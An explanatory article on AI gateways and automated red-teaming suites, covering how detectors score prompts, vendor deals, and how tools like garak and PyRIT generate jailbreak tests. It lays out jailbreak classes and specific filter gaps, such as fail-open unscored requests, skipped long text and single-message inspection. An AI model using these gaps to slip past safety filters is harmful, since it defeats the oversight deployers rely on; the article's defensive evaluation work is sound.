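# AI gateways and automated red-teaming products: how they filter and test language-model traffic, and how they fare against new jailbreaks

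## What these products are, and what makes a jailbreak new

A large language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to answer or continue the text it receives. Companies build chatbots, search tools and coding assistants on these models. A security industry has developed around them, and two of its products deal with jailbreaks, which are inputs meant to make a model produce what its safety rules forbid. An AI gateway is a proxy, a server between an application and the language models it calls, that routes, logs and inspects requests and responses. Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to test it. An automated red-teaming product does this to an application on its owner's behalf, usually before launch, so that the owner learns of weaknesses in time to fix them.

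Attackers keep inventing jailbreaks, so a buyer wants to know how a gateway or test suite handles an attack that is new to its makers. The answer depends a good deal on what counts as new.

### One chatbot, before and after launch

A bank might put a customer-support chatbot on its website without training its own model. When a customer sends a message, the bank's application adds the conversation so far, perhaps some help-centre pages, and the bank's standing instructions: answer questions about accounts and cards, give no investment advice, and never disclose another customer's details. The application sends all of this to a model hosted by another company, then passes the reply back to the customer.

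An ordinary banking web application accepts a small, fixed set of operations, such as showing a balance or making a transfer, so the bank can protect it by listing those operations and refusing everything else. Molteni's *Cloudflare announces Firewall for AI* contrasts such an application with a language model to explain why the model needs more protection. Requests to a model arrive in natural language, so the bank can't list the permitted operations, and a bad request is harder to recognise than a known attack signature. The same prompt will also usually draw a different response each time.

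Once the chatbot is live, the gateway sits between the bank's application and the model, and every message and response passes through it. A detector (a rule, a classifier or another model) checks whether each one is an attack or harmful, and a guardrail links the result to an action such as blocking, redacting or logging. Fortinet, a network-security company, describes its FortiAIGate as a real-time control point between applications and models. Customers can set it to alert, deny or redact when it detects sensitive data.

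Much of what an AI gateway does is unrelated to attacks, and a product sold under that name may not look for jailbreaks at all. Portkey, a gateway that the security company Palo Alto Networks bought in 2026, sends each request to a suitable model and controls costs by counting tokens, the fragments of text by which providers usually bill. Palo Alto Networks (2026) says it also protects against malicious behaviour. Other vendors sell routing and security separately. In September 2026 the network company Fastly launched one product that routes model calls through a single endpoint, with budgets and failover, and another that evaluates prompts in the request path and blocks malicious ones, as Help Net Security's *Fastly gives enterprises real-time control over AI models and agents* (2026) reports.

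The bank's engineers mainly use the red-teaming suite some weeks earlier. They point it at a test copy of the chatbot, and it sends attacks, some stored and some newly written by a model. A scorer then judges which attacks succeeded. CrowdStrike (2026) outlines the steps for Dreadnode, a testing company it has agreed to buy. The customer describes in plain language what to test. The product then runs more than 100 known attack strategies, including jailbreaks, prompt injection and multi-turn attacks, ranks the findings by severity and exports a report that the customer can use to decide whether to launch. Testing can also continue after launch. Fortinet (2026), announcing its purchase of the start-up Virtue AI, describes that company's automated red teaming as a continuous check that identifies new risks with every model update. This is sensible because a new version of a model may be vulnerable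 to an attack that the old one resisted.

The bank also gets some protection from the model's developer, which has trained the model to refuse certain requests and may run its own classifiers around it. Cisco's marketing contrasts its product, AI Defense, with "safety guardrails built into individual AI models" and promises consistent controls across many models. The distinction is real. The developer's safeguards apply the developer's policy to one model or family, while the gateway applies the bank's policy, including rules that no developer would write, such as the ban on investment advice, and stays in place when the bank changes models.

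When a jailbreak fails against the finished chatbot, the gateway may have blocked it, the developer's classifier may have caught it, or the model may have refused. A test result for the whole chatbot does not show which of these happened. A good result for a developer's own classifier is also no evidence of how well a commercial gateway works.

### Attacks and rates

The examples in this table all concern the bank's chatbot, and the numbers are invented.

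| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | Input meant to make a model produce what its safety rules forbid | A user wraps a request for help with card fraud in a piece of fiction |
| Prompt injection | Input that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of the developer or user | A document uploaded to the chat contains text telling the model to disclose account data |
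| Single-turn attack | An attack contained in one message | The fiction and the request arrive together |
| Multi-turn attack | A jailbreak spread over several messages, none of which need look harmful alone | Ten ordinary-looking questions about card security add up to help with fraud |
| Detection rate | The share of attacks that a detector flags | The detector flags 90 of 100 attacks: 90% |
| False-positive rate | The share of harmless inputs that a detector flags | The detector flags 100 of 10,000 ordinary questions: 1% |
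| Attack success rate | The share of attack attempts that obtain the forbidden output | 6 of 200 attempts succeed: 3% |

Jailbreaks and prompt injections overlap, and many vendors claim their filters stop both, but the two are different problems. Molteni's standard example of prompt injection is a CV that the applicant has altered to sway a résumé-screening tool. The harm is that the applicant is giving the tool instructions, even if its output breaks no safety rule. A detector could be good at spotting instructions planted in documents and poor at spotting a user who gradually persuades a model to break its rules, so a detection rate for one kind of attack should not be taken as the rate for the other.

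The detection rate and the attack success rate also don't add up to 100%. The model may refuse an attack that the detector misses, and a flagged attack may still succeed if the bank has set the guardrail only to log.

When attacks are rare, even a 1% false-positive rate can make most flags false. Suppose the bank's chatbot receives 100,000 messages and 100 of them are attacks. With the rates in the table, the detector flags 90 attacks and 999 harmless messages, so about eleven in twelve flags are false. The bank will be tempted to make the detector less sensitive, which will lower its detection rate. Because a detector that flags everything has a detection rate of 100%, a detection rate is of little use without the false-positive rate measured at the same setting.

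Because some attacks span many messages, error and success rates can be compared only if their units are known (message, conversation, attempt or attacker). A detector that wrongly flags 1% of single messages would, if its errors were independent, flag at least one message in about 18% of harmless twenty-message conversations. Similarly, if each attack attempt had an independent 3% chance of success, someone who made fifty attempts would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, since attackers learn from refusals and some systems lock them out, but the chance of at least one success should still be higher over many attempts than over one.

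### Three degrees of novelty

Security people group attacks that work the same way, whatever their wording, into an attack class. Hiding a request in fiction is one such class. These classes make it possible to say how new a jailbreak is.

The least novel jailbreaks change only the wording. The attack belongs to a class the detector's makers have already collected, and it uses the same trick with different characters and another plot. A filter that compares messages with stored examples may miss it, but a classifier that has learned what such attacks have in common has a fair chance of catching it.

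A harder case is a known class of jailbreak in a new setting, such as a dataset that somebody else compiled or a context unlike those the detector learned from. Fiction-based jailbreaks collected from general-purpose chatbots may look different in customer-service chats, where irritated customers paste in statements and card numbers. The detector has to recognise the same trick when the subject, length and style of the text all change, and it may have learned to recognise the style instead of the trick.

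The hardest kind of new jailbreak to detect is a new class, an attack that works in a way nobody has collected an example of. If every collected jailbreak fit into one message, the first to work gradually over many messages would be a new class, and a detector that reads one message at a time would have nothing to flag. Researchers can simulate this situation by removing a known class from a detector's training data and then testing the detector on that class. This test is useful but imperfect, because researchers can only remove a class that somebody has already found.

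The boundaries between these cases are not sharp. The more narrowly someone defines classes of attack, the more often a jailbreak will count as a new class rather than new wording for an old one. Novelty also depends on which collection of known attacks is used for comparison, and outsiders rarely know what a commercial detector was trained on. An attack that surprises one vendor may have been in a public dataset for a year, which would indicate a gap in the vendor's data rather than a new class of attack.

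Marketing tends to skip these distinctions. Palo Alto Networks expects its gateway to help "detect and stop novel, agent-based threats" but doesn't define "novel". The phrase could mean stopping reworded versions of known attacks or stopping an entirely new class of attack, which is a much larger claim. CrowdStrike is more precise about Dreadnode, describing its strategies as known. The same distinction applies to test suites. A suite that rewrites stored attacks can produce any number of new wordings, but that alone is no reason to expect it to produce a new class of attack.

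### Two meanings of "before deployment"

A vendor may claim to catch attacks before deployment, and the phrase has two meanings that call for different evidence.

Suppose the bank launches its chatbot in March, and in June somebody devises a new class of multi-turn jailbreak that works on it. The products can be judged by two standards. The first is whether the red-teaming suite revealed the weakness in February. To show that it did, the vendor would need a pre-launch record of the suite running an attack of that kind against the test copy and scoring it as a success. The second is whether the gateway, as it stood in June, blocked the attack the first time anybody used it. The evidence for that would be a result from a detector whose version and date were fixed before the attack appeared. A gateway that blocks the attack in July, after an update, has helped the bank but has met neither standard.

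A red-teaming suite may find a weakness that the gateway does not cover, or never try an attack that the gateway would block. Vendors increasingly connect the two products. CrowdStrike plans to turn Dreadnode's findings into policy recommendations for Falcon Guardian, its runtime product. Mindgard (2026), a specialist in testing, now passes its findings and suggested guardrail rules to "guardian agents", AI programs that customers use to supervise and repair their other AI systems. Its founder, Peter Garraghan, claims that this produces a "lasting fix" for every successful attack.

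The arrangement shortens the time between finding a hole and closing it, but a rule written for one attack may fail when somebody rewords the attack. The gateway also gets rules only for attacks the suite found. If the suite had no attack of June's class in February, the gateway receives no rule for that class.

### Who sells them

Agent Security Index's *Prompt-injection firewalls & guardrails* (2026), a directory last updated in November 2026, lists 17 filters. Five are open source or have an open-source edition, and the rest are commercial products or cloud services. Amazon and Microsoft offer filters as part of their clouds. Akamai and Cloudflare, which carry web traffic for other companies, sell filters that run at the edge of their networks. Cloudflare's Firewall for AI, which was still in development when Molteni described it, is now called AI Security for Apps. Agent Security Index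 checks the entries against vendors' sites and other public sources, and it marks lab results for these four companies' products as pending, so a listing is not evidence of quality.

Specialist start-ups supply much of the rest, and they are attracting investment. HiddenLayer, based in Austin, raised $100 million for runtime security in September 2026 (Arghire, 2026, *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security*). Fortinet cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that spending on securing AI systems and agents, a wider market than jailbreak filters, will grow from $2.8 billion in 2026 to $16.4 billion by 2030.

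Larger companies have bought many of the specialists. Cisco acquired Robust Intelligence in 2024. An update to Cisco's *Fortifying the future of security for AI* (2024) gives the completion date as 24 September, but a later Cisco page gives October. The later page credits the start-up with both algorithmic red teaming and an "AI Firewall". Palo Alto Networks (2025) completed its purchase of Protect AI on 22 July 2025, and SecurityInfoWatch's *Palo Alto Networks Completes Acquisition of Protect AI* lists red teaming and runtime protection among the functions the deal combined. The acquisition of Portkey's gateway followed on 29 May 2026.

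Two more deals came within a week of each other in September 2025. F5, which sells equipment and software for managing application traffic, announced that it would pay $180 million in cash for CalypsoAI (SiliconANGLE, *F5 acquires AI security provider CalypsoAI for $180M*, 2025). F5 has since completed the purchase and introduced two products, AI Guardrails and AI Red Team. Check Point (2025) agreed to buy Lakera, a company in Zurich, for an estimated $300 million (CTech, *Check Point acquires Lakera in $300 million deal to expand AI security*). That deal has also closed, and *Check Point completes acquisition of Lakera to secure the world's AI transformation* describes a platform that combines guardrails and red teaming. CTech includes Cato Networks' purchase of Aim, SentinelOne's of Prompt Security and Tenable's of Apex in the same wave of acquisitions.

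OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo differs from the others because the buyer develops models. Promptfoo makes a widely used open-source tool for evaluating and red-teaming applications. Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Acquires Security Startup Promptfoo to Fortify AI Agents* (2026) reported the deal in March. OpenAI promised to keep developing the open-source project and, once the acquisition was final, to build the technology into Frontier, its platform for running AI "coworkers". Promptfoo now describes itself as part of OpenAI, which sells models that the tool is used to test. The tool keeps its permissive MIT licence, so outsiders can still read its code.

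Cisco, Palo Alto Networks, Check Point, F5 and Fortinet each own both a filter and a means of testing it, and CrowdStrike will join them if its Dreadnode deal, signed in November 2026, closes as planned. The pairing is convenient for customers, but it gives anyone weighing the evidence a reason to ask where the test attacks came from. If a vendor draws on the same collection of attacks to train its detector and to build its test suite, a high detection rate on that suite shows at most that the detector can handle new wordings of known attacks.

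## How a gateway inspects a request and a response

Vendors document the systems around their detectors in some detail. This documentation is good evidence of how a product should work and often includes limits that the marketing leaves out, but it doesn't show how often a detector is right.

### A message to the bank's chatbot

Cloudflare's documentation is detailed enough for an outsider to follow one message from the customer to the model and back. The company sells two filters. AI Security for Apps, part of its web firewall, stands between the customer and the bank's application. AI Gateway stands between the application and the model, as Cloudflare's *Guardrails* explains, so only it is an AI gateway in the strict sense. A filter's position determines which text it can inspect. The firewall receives what the customer's browser sends, while AI Gateway receives the fuller request that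 the application builds from it.

Before any detector runs, a gateway normally checks the caller's credentials, usually a secret key, and chooses the model to receive the request. The filter also has to find the prompt. According to Cloudflare's *AI Security for Apps*, the firewall scans only requests that are in JSON, a text format for structured data, and that go to parts of a site labeled as AI. Cloudflare identifies these parts by their behavior and needs enough valid traffic to be confident, so it may take a while to discover a new chatbot with few users.

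Different applications put the prompt in different parts of a request. Cloudflare's *AI Security for Apps is now generally available* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the providers whose formats the firewall recognises. When the firewall doesn't recognise the format, it scans the whole request. This is safer, but it can cause false alarms, for example when a customer's name in a neighbouring field sets off the detector for personal data.

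Several detectors then examine the prompt at the same time. Radwan and Deschamps explain in *Block unsafe prompts targeting your LLM endpoints with Firewall for AI* that the delay therefore depends on the slowest detector rather than their combined time. Cloudflare waits at most two seconds, then uses the results it has.

The results go into fields that the bank can use in its firewall rules. Cloudflare's *AI Security for Apps fields* lists fields for personal data, unsafe topics, customer-defined topics and the approximate token count, as well as an injection score from 1 to 99, where a low score means high risk. There is no separate field for jailbreaks, but Cloudflare defines prompt injection as a prompt designed to subvert the developer's specified behaviour, which covers many jailbreaks.

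A score below 20 means that the prompt "strongly resembles known injection patterns", according to Cloudflare's *Prompt injection detection*. A reworded attack may still resemble a known one, but a new class of attack may not, and this description gives no reason to expect a low score for it.

The score has no effect until the bank writes a rule. For customers who want few false positives, Cloudflare suggests blocking scores below 20. If the fraud story scores 33, that rule lets it through. A rule that challenges scores below 40 makes the sender pass a check for bots. A stricter rule that blocks scores below 50 stops the story, but it also blocks more harmless messages. Cloudflare advises customers to start by logging and reading prompts that score below 40. It recommends lowering the threshold if the rule catches legitimate messages, raising it if attacks get through, and switching to blocking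 once they are confident in the rule.

Rules can also combine the score with information about the sender. One of Cloudflare's examples blocks a prompt only if it has a low injection score and probably comes from a bot. This reduces false positives, but it also lets through attacks that a person types by hand, as someone attacking the bank's chatbot through a patient conversation might well do.

The firewall scans only incoming requests, so if the story reaches the model, the firewall will not inspect the reply. According to Cloudflare's *Usage considerations*, AI Gateway's guardrails can check both prompts and responses against 13 hazard categories, such as non-violent crimes and specialised advice, and the bank can ignore, flag or block each category. A separate detector looks for prompt injection.

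Checking the reply is especially useful against new jailbreaks because the detector doesn't have to recognise the trick. Instructions for card fraud look much the same whether the customer got them with a story or with a new method. This works less well if an attacker gets the instructions in pieces that each look harmless.

Finally, the products keep logs. Cloudflare's *Log mode versus production mode* describes two settings for the firewall. In normal use, the firewall logs only information about the request, such as its scores. In log mode, which Cloudflare recommends for evaluation and tuning, it stores the full request in encrypted form. Neither setting stores the model's responses. If the bank learned in July of a multi-turn attack that began in June, the firewall's normal logs would not contain the messages the bank needed to look for earlier cases.

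### Scores and actions in other products

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, introduced separate checks for jailbreaks, prompt injection and prompt leakage (getting a model to reveal its developer's instructions) in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026). Each check returns a score between 0 and 1. According to *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application*, the interface only detects, and the customer's application has to decide whether to block, redact or warn.

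Google's filter, Model Armor, uses confidence levels instead of numeric scores. A customer can act on high-confidence detections only, on medium and above, or on low and above. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* suggests that the lowest setting could suit jailbreak detection where a miss would have serious consequences, but its example configuration starts at medium and moves to high if there are too many false positives. Two customers may therefore have quite different detection rates.

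Microsoft's Prompt Shields, which look for jailbreaks in users' messages and for hidden instructions in documents, report detection and action separately. In one of Microsoft's sample results, "detected" is true and "filtered" is false, which means the detector recognised a jailbreak but the guardrail let it through. A customer would see this after choosing to annotate attacks rather than block them. Google's Model Armor has a similar inspect-only mode, and even in blocking mode it returns a verdict that the calling service has to enforce.

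### What different detectors can recognise

The simplest detectors match patterns. Kong, which makes gateways for many kinds of web traffic, lets customers list permitted and forbidden regular expressions, a notation for describing strings of text. Apache APISIX, an open-source gateway, has a similar add-on called *ai-prompt-guard*, which can require a message to match a permitted pattern before checking it for forbidden ones. Patterns are good at finding card numbers or the stock phrases of a widely copied jailbreak, but they match only what somebody has written down. Radwan and Deschamps reject keyword lists for detecting unsafe topics because they are easy to bypass and ignore context. Neither Kong nor Apache APISIX says how much delay pattern matching adds, but it should be small because the gateway doesn't have to call a model.

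Similarity detectors can catch reworded prompts. The gateway uses an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. Kong's *AI Semantic Prompt Guard Policy* compares each new message with stored prompts that the customer has allowed or forbidden. In Kong's example, a request matches a forbidden question about picking a lock at a distance of 0.12 (a smaller distance means a closer match). A new class of attack may be far from every forbidden prompt, and then the deny list will miss it.

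An allow list handles new jailbreaks better, because Kong rejects any message that doesn't resemble the bank's stored examples of permitted questions. However, it can also reject legitimate questions that the bank didn't anticipate. An allow list is also weak against a multi-turn attack made up of ordinary-looking questions about card security, since those are close to what the bank permits. Kong does not give the delay for this detector either, but it should be slower than pattern matching because each check calls an embedding model and searches a database.

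A trained classifier doesn't need a close match, because it learns from labelled examples which features separate attacks from harmless text. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes classifiers that rate hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm on four severity levels, plus an optional yes-or-no classifier for jailbreaks. Cloudflare's AI Gateway uses a small classifier, Prompt Guard 2, to look for prompt injection. Judging by the models' names, it has 86 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training), about a hundredth as many as the safety model Cloudflare runs beside it. Small classifiers are usually quick, but neither company documents how much delay its classifiers add.

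The attacks a classifier can recognise depend on its training examples. Microsoft lists four classes of user attack that Prompt Shields recognises: attempts to change the system's rules, fake conversations embedded in a message, role-play and encoded text. Each can fit into a single message. Microsoft does not list gradual escalation over many messages or claim to detect it, though the classifier might still catch some of it.

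Safety models are language models trained further to judge content. Cloudflare uses Llama Guard 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, which classifies a text as safe or unsafe and names the category of hazard if it is unsafe. Radwan and Deschamps chose it because language models take context into account and can classify topics from few or no examples. They also warn that the model's knowledge stops at a fixed date, which makes it less reliable on subjects such as elections.

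A safety model classifies a text mainly by its subject, so it could flag the fraud in the customer's story even if it wasn't trained on similar stories. It is poorly suited to detecting prompt injection, because a text such as a CV with instructions to a screening tool may fit none of the hazard categories. This is presumably why Cloudflare uses a separate classifier for injections.

Safety models are slow enough for users to notice. Cloudflare says Llama Guard usually adds about 500 milliseconds per request, and more for long texts. Arora (2025), in *An Introduction to Real-Time Guardrails using Qwen3Guard*, measured a delay of 1 to 1.5 seconds for Qwen3Guard, which also has a "controversial" label for cases between safe and unsafe. These figures come from different models on different hardware, so they indicate only the order of magnitude.

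The most flexible detector is a general language model acting as a judge. The customer writes a policy in plain language, and the gateway sends it to the model with the text and asks for a verdict. The bank could describe its ban on investment advice in a paragraph and change it the same afternoon. A judge can also read a long conversation and consider where it is heading. However, it adds cost and delay, and the attacker's text may contain instructions aimed at the judge. Cloudflare's custom topics offer some of the same flexibility by letting customers name a topic and receive a relevance score, but the company doesn't say what kind of model produces the score or document a delay for custom topics.

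### One message or the whole conversation

The application resends the conversation with each request, so a gateway between the application and the model usually receives the history. Ignoring that history is a design choice by the vendor.

Google Cloud lists as a limitation that Model Armor inspects each prompt and response independently and keeps no context across turns. Model Armor would therefore judge each of the ten questions about card security separately. Kong's similarity detector also reads only the latest user message by default, but customers can include earlier turns.

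Gateways can call other companies' detectors, which adds another setting to check. Kong's *AI GCP Model Armor* describes an add-on that sends text to Google's Model Armor filter and, by default, includes only the last chat message. Changing that default would send more text, but Model Armor would still treat it as a single turn.

For requests in OpenAI's format, Cloudflare's firewall looks for the prompt in every message on the list, so any earlier messages in the request could reach the detector. Cloudflare doesn't explain on its injection score page whether the detector scores the messages together, scores them separately or scores only the latest. Microsoft doesn't state on its Prompt Shields page whether Prompt Shields reads earlier turns either.

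Pattern matchers are the crudest detectors, but they may scan the most text. Kong's scans all user messages unless the customer tells it to ignore the history, and Apache APISIX offers the same choice. Scanning the history can find a forbidden phrase in any one message, but pattern matching can't recognise a request that only becomes clear when the messages are taken together.

A compromise is to read a window of recent text. *Context aware inspection of generative artificial intelligence traffic using a sliding window*, a patent, describes a security system that stores prompts and responses in chunks as they arrive. The system gives a language model the newest chunk and several earlier ones, then moves the window forward. The window could still leave out the beginning of an attack spread over more text than it holds. A patent doesn't show that anybody sells the design or that it works, and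 it takes experiments to show whether reading more of a conversation improves detection.

Checking earlier messages as well as the newest one costs more. LiteLLM's *Azure Content Safety Guardrail* gives Microsoft's billing unit as one record per 1,000 characters, rounded up for each request. If a customer sends twenty messages of 500 characters each, checking only the newest message each time uses 20 records, while rechecking all of the customer's messages after each new one uses 110. Rechecking may also add delay. Vendors therefore have a commercial reason to check only the latest message by default.

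### Limits on length and language

Length limits change quickly. Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes* record a limit of 2,000 tokens for all filters in May 2025, 10,000 for the jailbreak filter that July, and 65,536 by August 2026. From July 2025, most of Google's filters returned a result meaning "skipped" if they found nothing malicious in text over the limit. An application that treated this result as a pass would have let unchecked text through.

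Microsoft limits each Prompt Shields request to 10,000 characters. TrueFoundry's gateway, which can call the service, splits longer prompts into requests of at most 9,500 characters. Cloudflare's AI Gateway also splits long texts and checks the pieces separately. This checks all of the text, but a detector may miss an attack whose meaning depends on two distant parts, much as it may miss one spread over several messages.

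Filters can also have gaps in some languages. Microsoft lists eight languages on which it trained and tested *Prompt Shields*, and advises customers to do their own testing. Kong warns that similarity scores for the same prompt can differ between languages, so a filter may miss a forbidden prompt when it is translated. A bank with customers in many countries would need to test the filter separately in each language they use.

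| Product | Earlier messages | Length | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare AI Gateway guardrails (Cloudflare) | Not stated | No maximum stated; splits long texts | Llama Guard supports eight, including Hindi and Thai |
| Google Model Armor (Google Cloud) | Not read | 65,536 tokens | Tested in nine; quality may vary in others |
| Microsoft Prompt Shields (Microsoft) | Not stated | 10,000 characters per request | Trained and tested in eight; quality may vary in others |
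| Kong semantic guard (Kong) | Read only if the customer turns this on | Not stated | Depends on the embedding model |

Model Armor also does not decode encoded text, whereas Microsoft lists encoding among the attacks that its Prompt Shields detect. Filters with similar descriptions can therefore differ in whether they cover an attack class, even one that has been public for years.

### Streaming replies and failed detectors

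Chat applications often stream a reply, which means showing it while the model is still writing. The gateway must then either delay the text or release some of it unchecked.

Cloudflare's AI Gateway handles responses differently depending on which of its interfaces the bank uses. On one, the guardrails hold back the whole response, check it and deliver it in one piece, so the reply no longer streams. On the other, they check the response and log the result, but the customer receives the full response whatever the result. Prompts go through the normal checks on both interfaces. A bank that had set its guardrails to block harmful responses might not realise that the second interface only logs them.

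Bedrock's guardrails by default hold back one or more chunks of the response until they have checked them, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*. AWS describes this as slower but more accurate than the asynchronous mode it also offers. Microsoft's filter shows the user each segment as it is ready and stops the stream when it detects harmful content, so the user may have read the beginning by then.

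Google made Model Armor's streaming checks generally available in July 2026, but a customer who reaches Model Armor through another company's gateway depends on how that gateway handles responses. Bifrost waits for the complete response before sending it to Google. Kong's add-on buffers the response and cuts it off if Model Armor finds unsafe content.

A detector can also be unavailable. The system may then let traffic through, which engineers call failing open, or block it, which they call failing closed. Microsoft's content filter fails open. If it is down or too slow, the request completes without filtering, and the response contains an error message that the bank's application can look for. Cloudflare's AI Gateway fails closed if the bank has set at least one category to block, so the chatbot would stop working whenever the gateway couldn't reach the safety model. If the bank has chosen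 only to flag, requests go through unchecked.

Cloudflare's firewall can also fail open in a less obvious way. Its *cf.llm.prompt.injection_score* field is 100 for any request that Cloudflare did not score. Low scores mean danger, so a rule that blocks scores below 20 will let an unscored request through. A bank that preferred to fail closed would need another rule for scores of 100.

Kong's page on its similarity detector doesn't explain what happens when the embedding service is down, and Google's overview of Model Armor doesn't cover filter outages. In *Rolling Out AI Gateway Guardrails*, a post for another gateway vendor, Lin (2026) advises customers to decide how to handle streaming and failed detectors before they start blocking traffic.

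### The case for filtering at a gateway

Vendors mainly argue that a customer can write one policy and apply it to every model. Radwan and Deschamps give the example of a financial company that wants all its models to answer only questions about finance. The customer also avoids changing each application. InfoQ (2025) reports that Model Armor can inspect traffic in Apigee, Google's proxy for web services, without changes to the systems behind it.

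This benefits large organisations. Rick Radinger of Newfold Digital, which owns several web-hosting brands, says in Cloudflare's launch announcement that most of the company's teams build their own safeguards, that gaps are inevitable, and that he looks forward to using the firewall as a fail-safe. A customer's quotation in a launch announcement is weak evidence that the product works, but the problem he describes doesn't depend on whether it does.

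Arora doubts that guardrails are necessary when modern models already have robust safety training. The bank still needs a filter for its own rules, but his doubt is more persuasive for general jailbreaks, where a gateway may take a second to look for an attack that the model would have refused anyway. The gateway's value against those jailbreaks depends on how often it catches attacks that the model would not refuse.

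Logs can help a security team notice attacks that it hasn't thought to block. Google recommends Model Armor's inspect-only mode for this purpose, among others. But a log that records only what a detector has flagged will miss a new jailbreak that no detector recognises. Keeping unflagged conversations as well helps, but it brings privacy obligations, which vendors avoid by storing as little as they can.

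A gateway also makes casual attacks harder. Many people who try jailbreaks copy them, and a detector that recognises the popular ones can stop these people at little cost to the bank. Challenges slow automated attempts. A more determined attacker can learn from each refusal, so its wording matters. Kong can return a message showing the forbidden prompt and how closely the request matched it, but recommends this only for development and trusted internal users. Outsiders should get a generic error.

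Vendors can also update a detector without retraining the model behind it. The company that makes the bank's model may release a new version every few months, while the gateway's vendor can respond to an attack as soon as it has a better detector. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for roughly 20% of the web, says it is exploring ways to spot new attack patterns on some sites before they reach others, but it has not yet documented such a feature.

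Google's release notes for Model Armor show how long an update can take to reach customers. On 25 May 2026, Google introduced numbered filter versions and released a third version with a new jailbreak detector. Customers on the "Latest" setting could use it at once, while those on "Stable" got it in most regions on 18 September, almost four months later. The delay protects customers from a sudden change in false positives, but a bank on Stable would still have been using a detector from before 25 May against an attack that appeared in June.

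## How red-teaming suites are built from collected attacks

When the bank tests its chatbot in February, the result depends heavily on which attacks the test suite's makers have collected by then. A test report may list thousands of tests based on only a few dozen attack ideas.

### Where the attacks come from

Many of the attacks are public. The developers of garak, an open-source scanner from the chip company NVIDIA, took theirs from research papers, public datasets and widely circulated online jailbreaks, as Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues explain in *garak* (2024). Researchers' attack code often needs a lot of changes before it runs elsewhere. The paper also cites interviews showing that red-teamers learned their methods mainly from online communities, especially on Twitter and Discord.

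Microsoft's open-source toolkit PyRIT also uses collected attacks. *PyRIT* (Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues, 2024) credits the toolkit's jailbreak templates to jailbreakchat.com, which has since gone offline. Companies that train filters could have copied the same templates while the site was up.

Vendors also have private sources of attacks. Microsoft's PyRIT toolkit grew out of scripts written for its red team's operations, and the team had used it in more than 100 of them by 2024. A company that filters customers' traffic can learn from attacks on those customers if its contracts and log settings let it keep the messages. Other companies run contests and pay outsiders to invent attacks.

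A suite's contents depend on its sources. Researchers tend to publish attacks they can automate and measure, while forum users share tricks that work by hand on popular chatbots. Customer traffic yields mostly attacks that a detector flagged or somebody noticed. A slow, multi-turn attack on a bank's chatbot could be missing from all three sources.

### From one jailbreak to 10,000 prompts

Suppose an analyst at a testing company finds a forum post whose author got a model to help with card fraud by presenting the request as part of a story. To make a probe from it, the analyst replaces the request with a placeholder, turning the story into a template. PyRIT stores many of its jailbreaks in this form. The analyst then pairs the template with a list of forbidden goals. For the bank, these might include getting help with card fraud, seeing another customer's balance and getting investment advice.

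The suite can also transform each prompt. PyRIT does this with converters, which can translate a prompt, rephrase it, change its tone, encode it or turn it into speech. Garak has a similar feature called buffs.

A suite that combines 40 templates, one for each attack class, with 25 goals and 10 transformations produces 40 × 25 × 10 = 10,000 prompts. Adding French translation as an eleventh transformation produces another 1,000 prompts but no new attack classes. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) credits Dreadnode with more than 70 attack strategies and more than 600 transformations. If every strategy worked with every transformation, there would be more than 42,000 combinations, not counting different goals.

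Each probe also needs a scorer. The simplest search the response for telltale words, such as a phrase models tend to produce after a particular jailbreak works. Derczynski and colleagues warn that such a scorer detects only one known failure, so garak also uses trained classifiers. PyRIT lets the user choose between rules, a classifier and a language model as a judge.

Language models make mistakes as scorers too. In NVISO's *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming*, a consultant ran Promptfoo against a deliberately vulnerable chatbot he had set up. The scorer marked 93.33% of the tests as passed. When he checked the results by hand, he found a successful attack that the scorer had missed, which lowered the pass rate to 86.66%. These percentages imply only 15 tests and two successful attacks, one of which the scorer caught.

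Because a model's responses vary, the suite may send each prompt several times. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), by Microsoft's red team, gives this variation as one reason to automate, since testing at scale helps a team estimate how likely a failure is.

After a run, garak produces a full record of prompts, responses and verdicts, a separate log of successful attacks, and a summary that lists the most successful probes first. Users can group the results using any of several published lists of weaknesses, and the choice of list affects which category looks worst.

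An overall success rate can also hide a serious weakness. If all 250 prompts in one of the 40 classes succeeded and every prompt in the other classes failed, the report would show a success rate of only 2.5%, even though an attacker who used that one class would get through every time.

### What the authors fix and what can vary

Of the three open-source tools, garak is the closest to a fixed library. Its developers write the probes, each aimed at one kind of weakness, and many probes send their prompts in a set order. The user chooses which probes to run and which transformations to apply. By May 2026, garak had more than 50 probe modules, according to Cankurt's *Garak*.

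Some attacks in the library adapt to the target. NVIDIA says its *garak* tool combines "static, dynamic, and adaptive probes". One adaptive probe uses a small attacker model that its developers trained on conversations in which people got a model to misbehave. This model reads the target's last reply and writes the next message. Users can retrain it on attacks that succeeded in their own scans.

Derczynski and colleagues added this probe because stored prompts become less useful over time. Developers fix the problems that a published dataset reveals, and the prompts may end up in the training data of later models. Scores then improve while the dataset resembles real attacks less, which they call dataset rot. An attacker model helps by producing new conversations, but training it on past successes teaches it to imitate them, so it is more likely to find new wording than a new class of attack.

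PyRIT gives a security team the parts to build its own attacks. In a multi-turn attack, a person writes a goal, such as getting a bank's chatbot to reveal another customer's details. An attacker model writes an opening message, the chatbot replies, and a scorer judges the reply. If the attack hasn't succeeded yet, the attacker model reads the conversation and writes another message. PyRIT includes this loop and ready-made versions of published attacks. The goal, the attacker model and every message can vary.

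When a model writes the attacks, the ideas may still come from a person. Lopez Munoz and colleagues tested PyRIT on Gandalf, a Lakera game in which players try to get a chatbot to reveal a password. The attacker model beat the first four of ten levels, but the researchers' instructions had suggested which kinds of trick to use. An attacker model might also find an approach that nobody suggested, but it takes experiments to show how often that happens.

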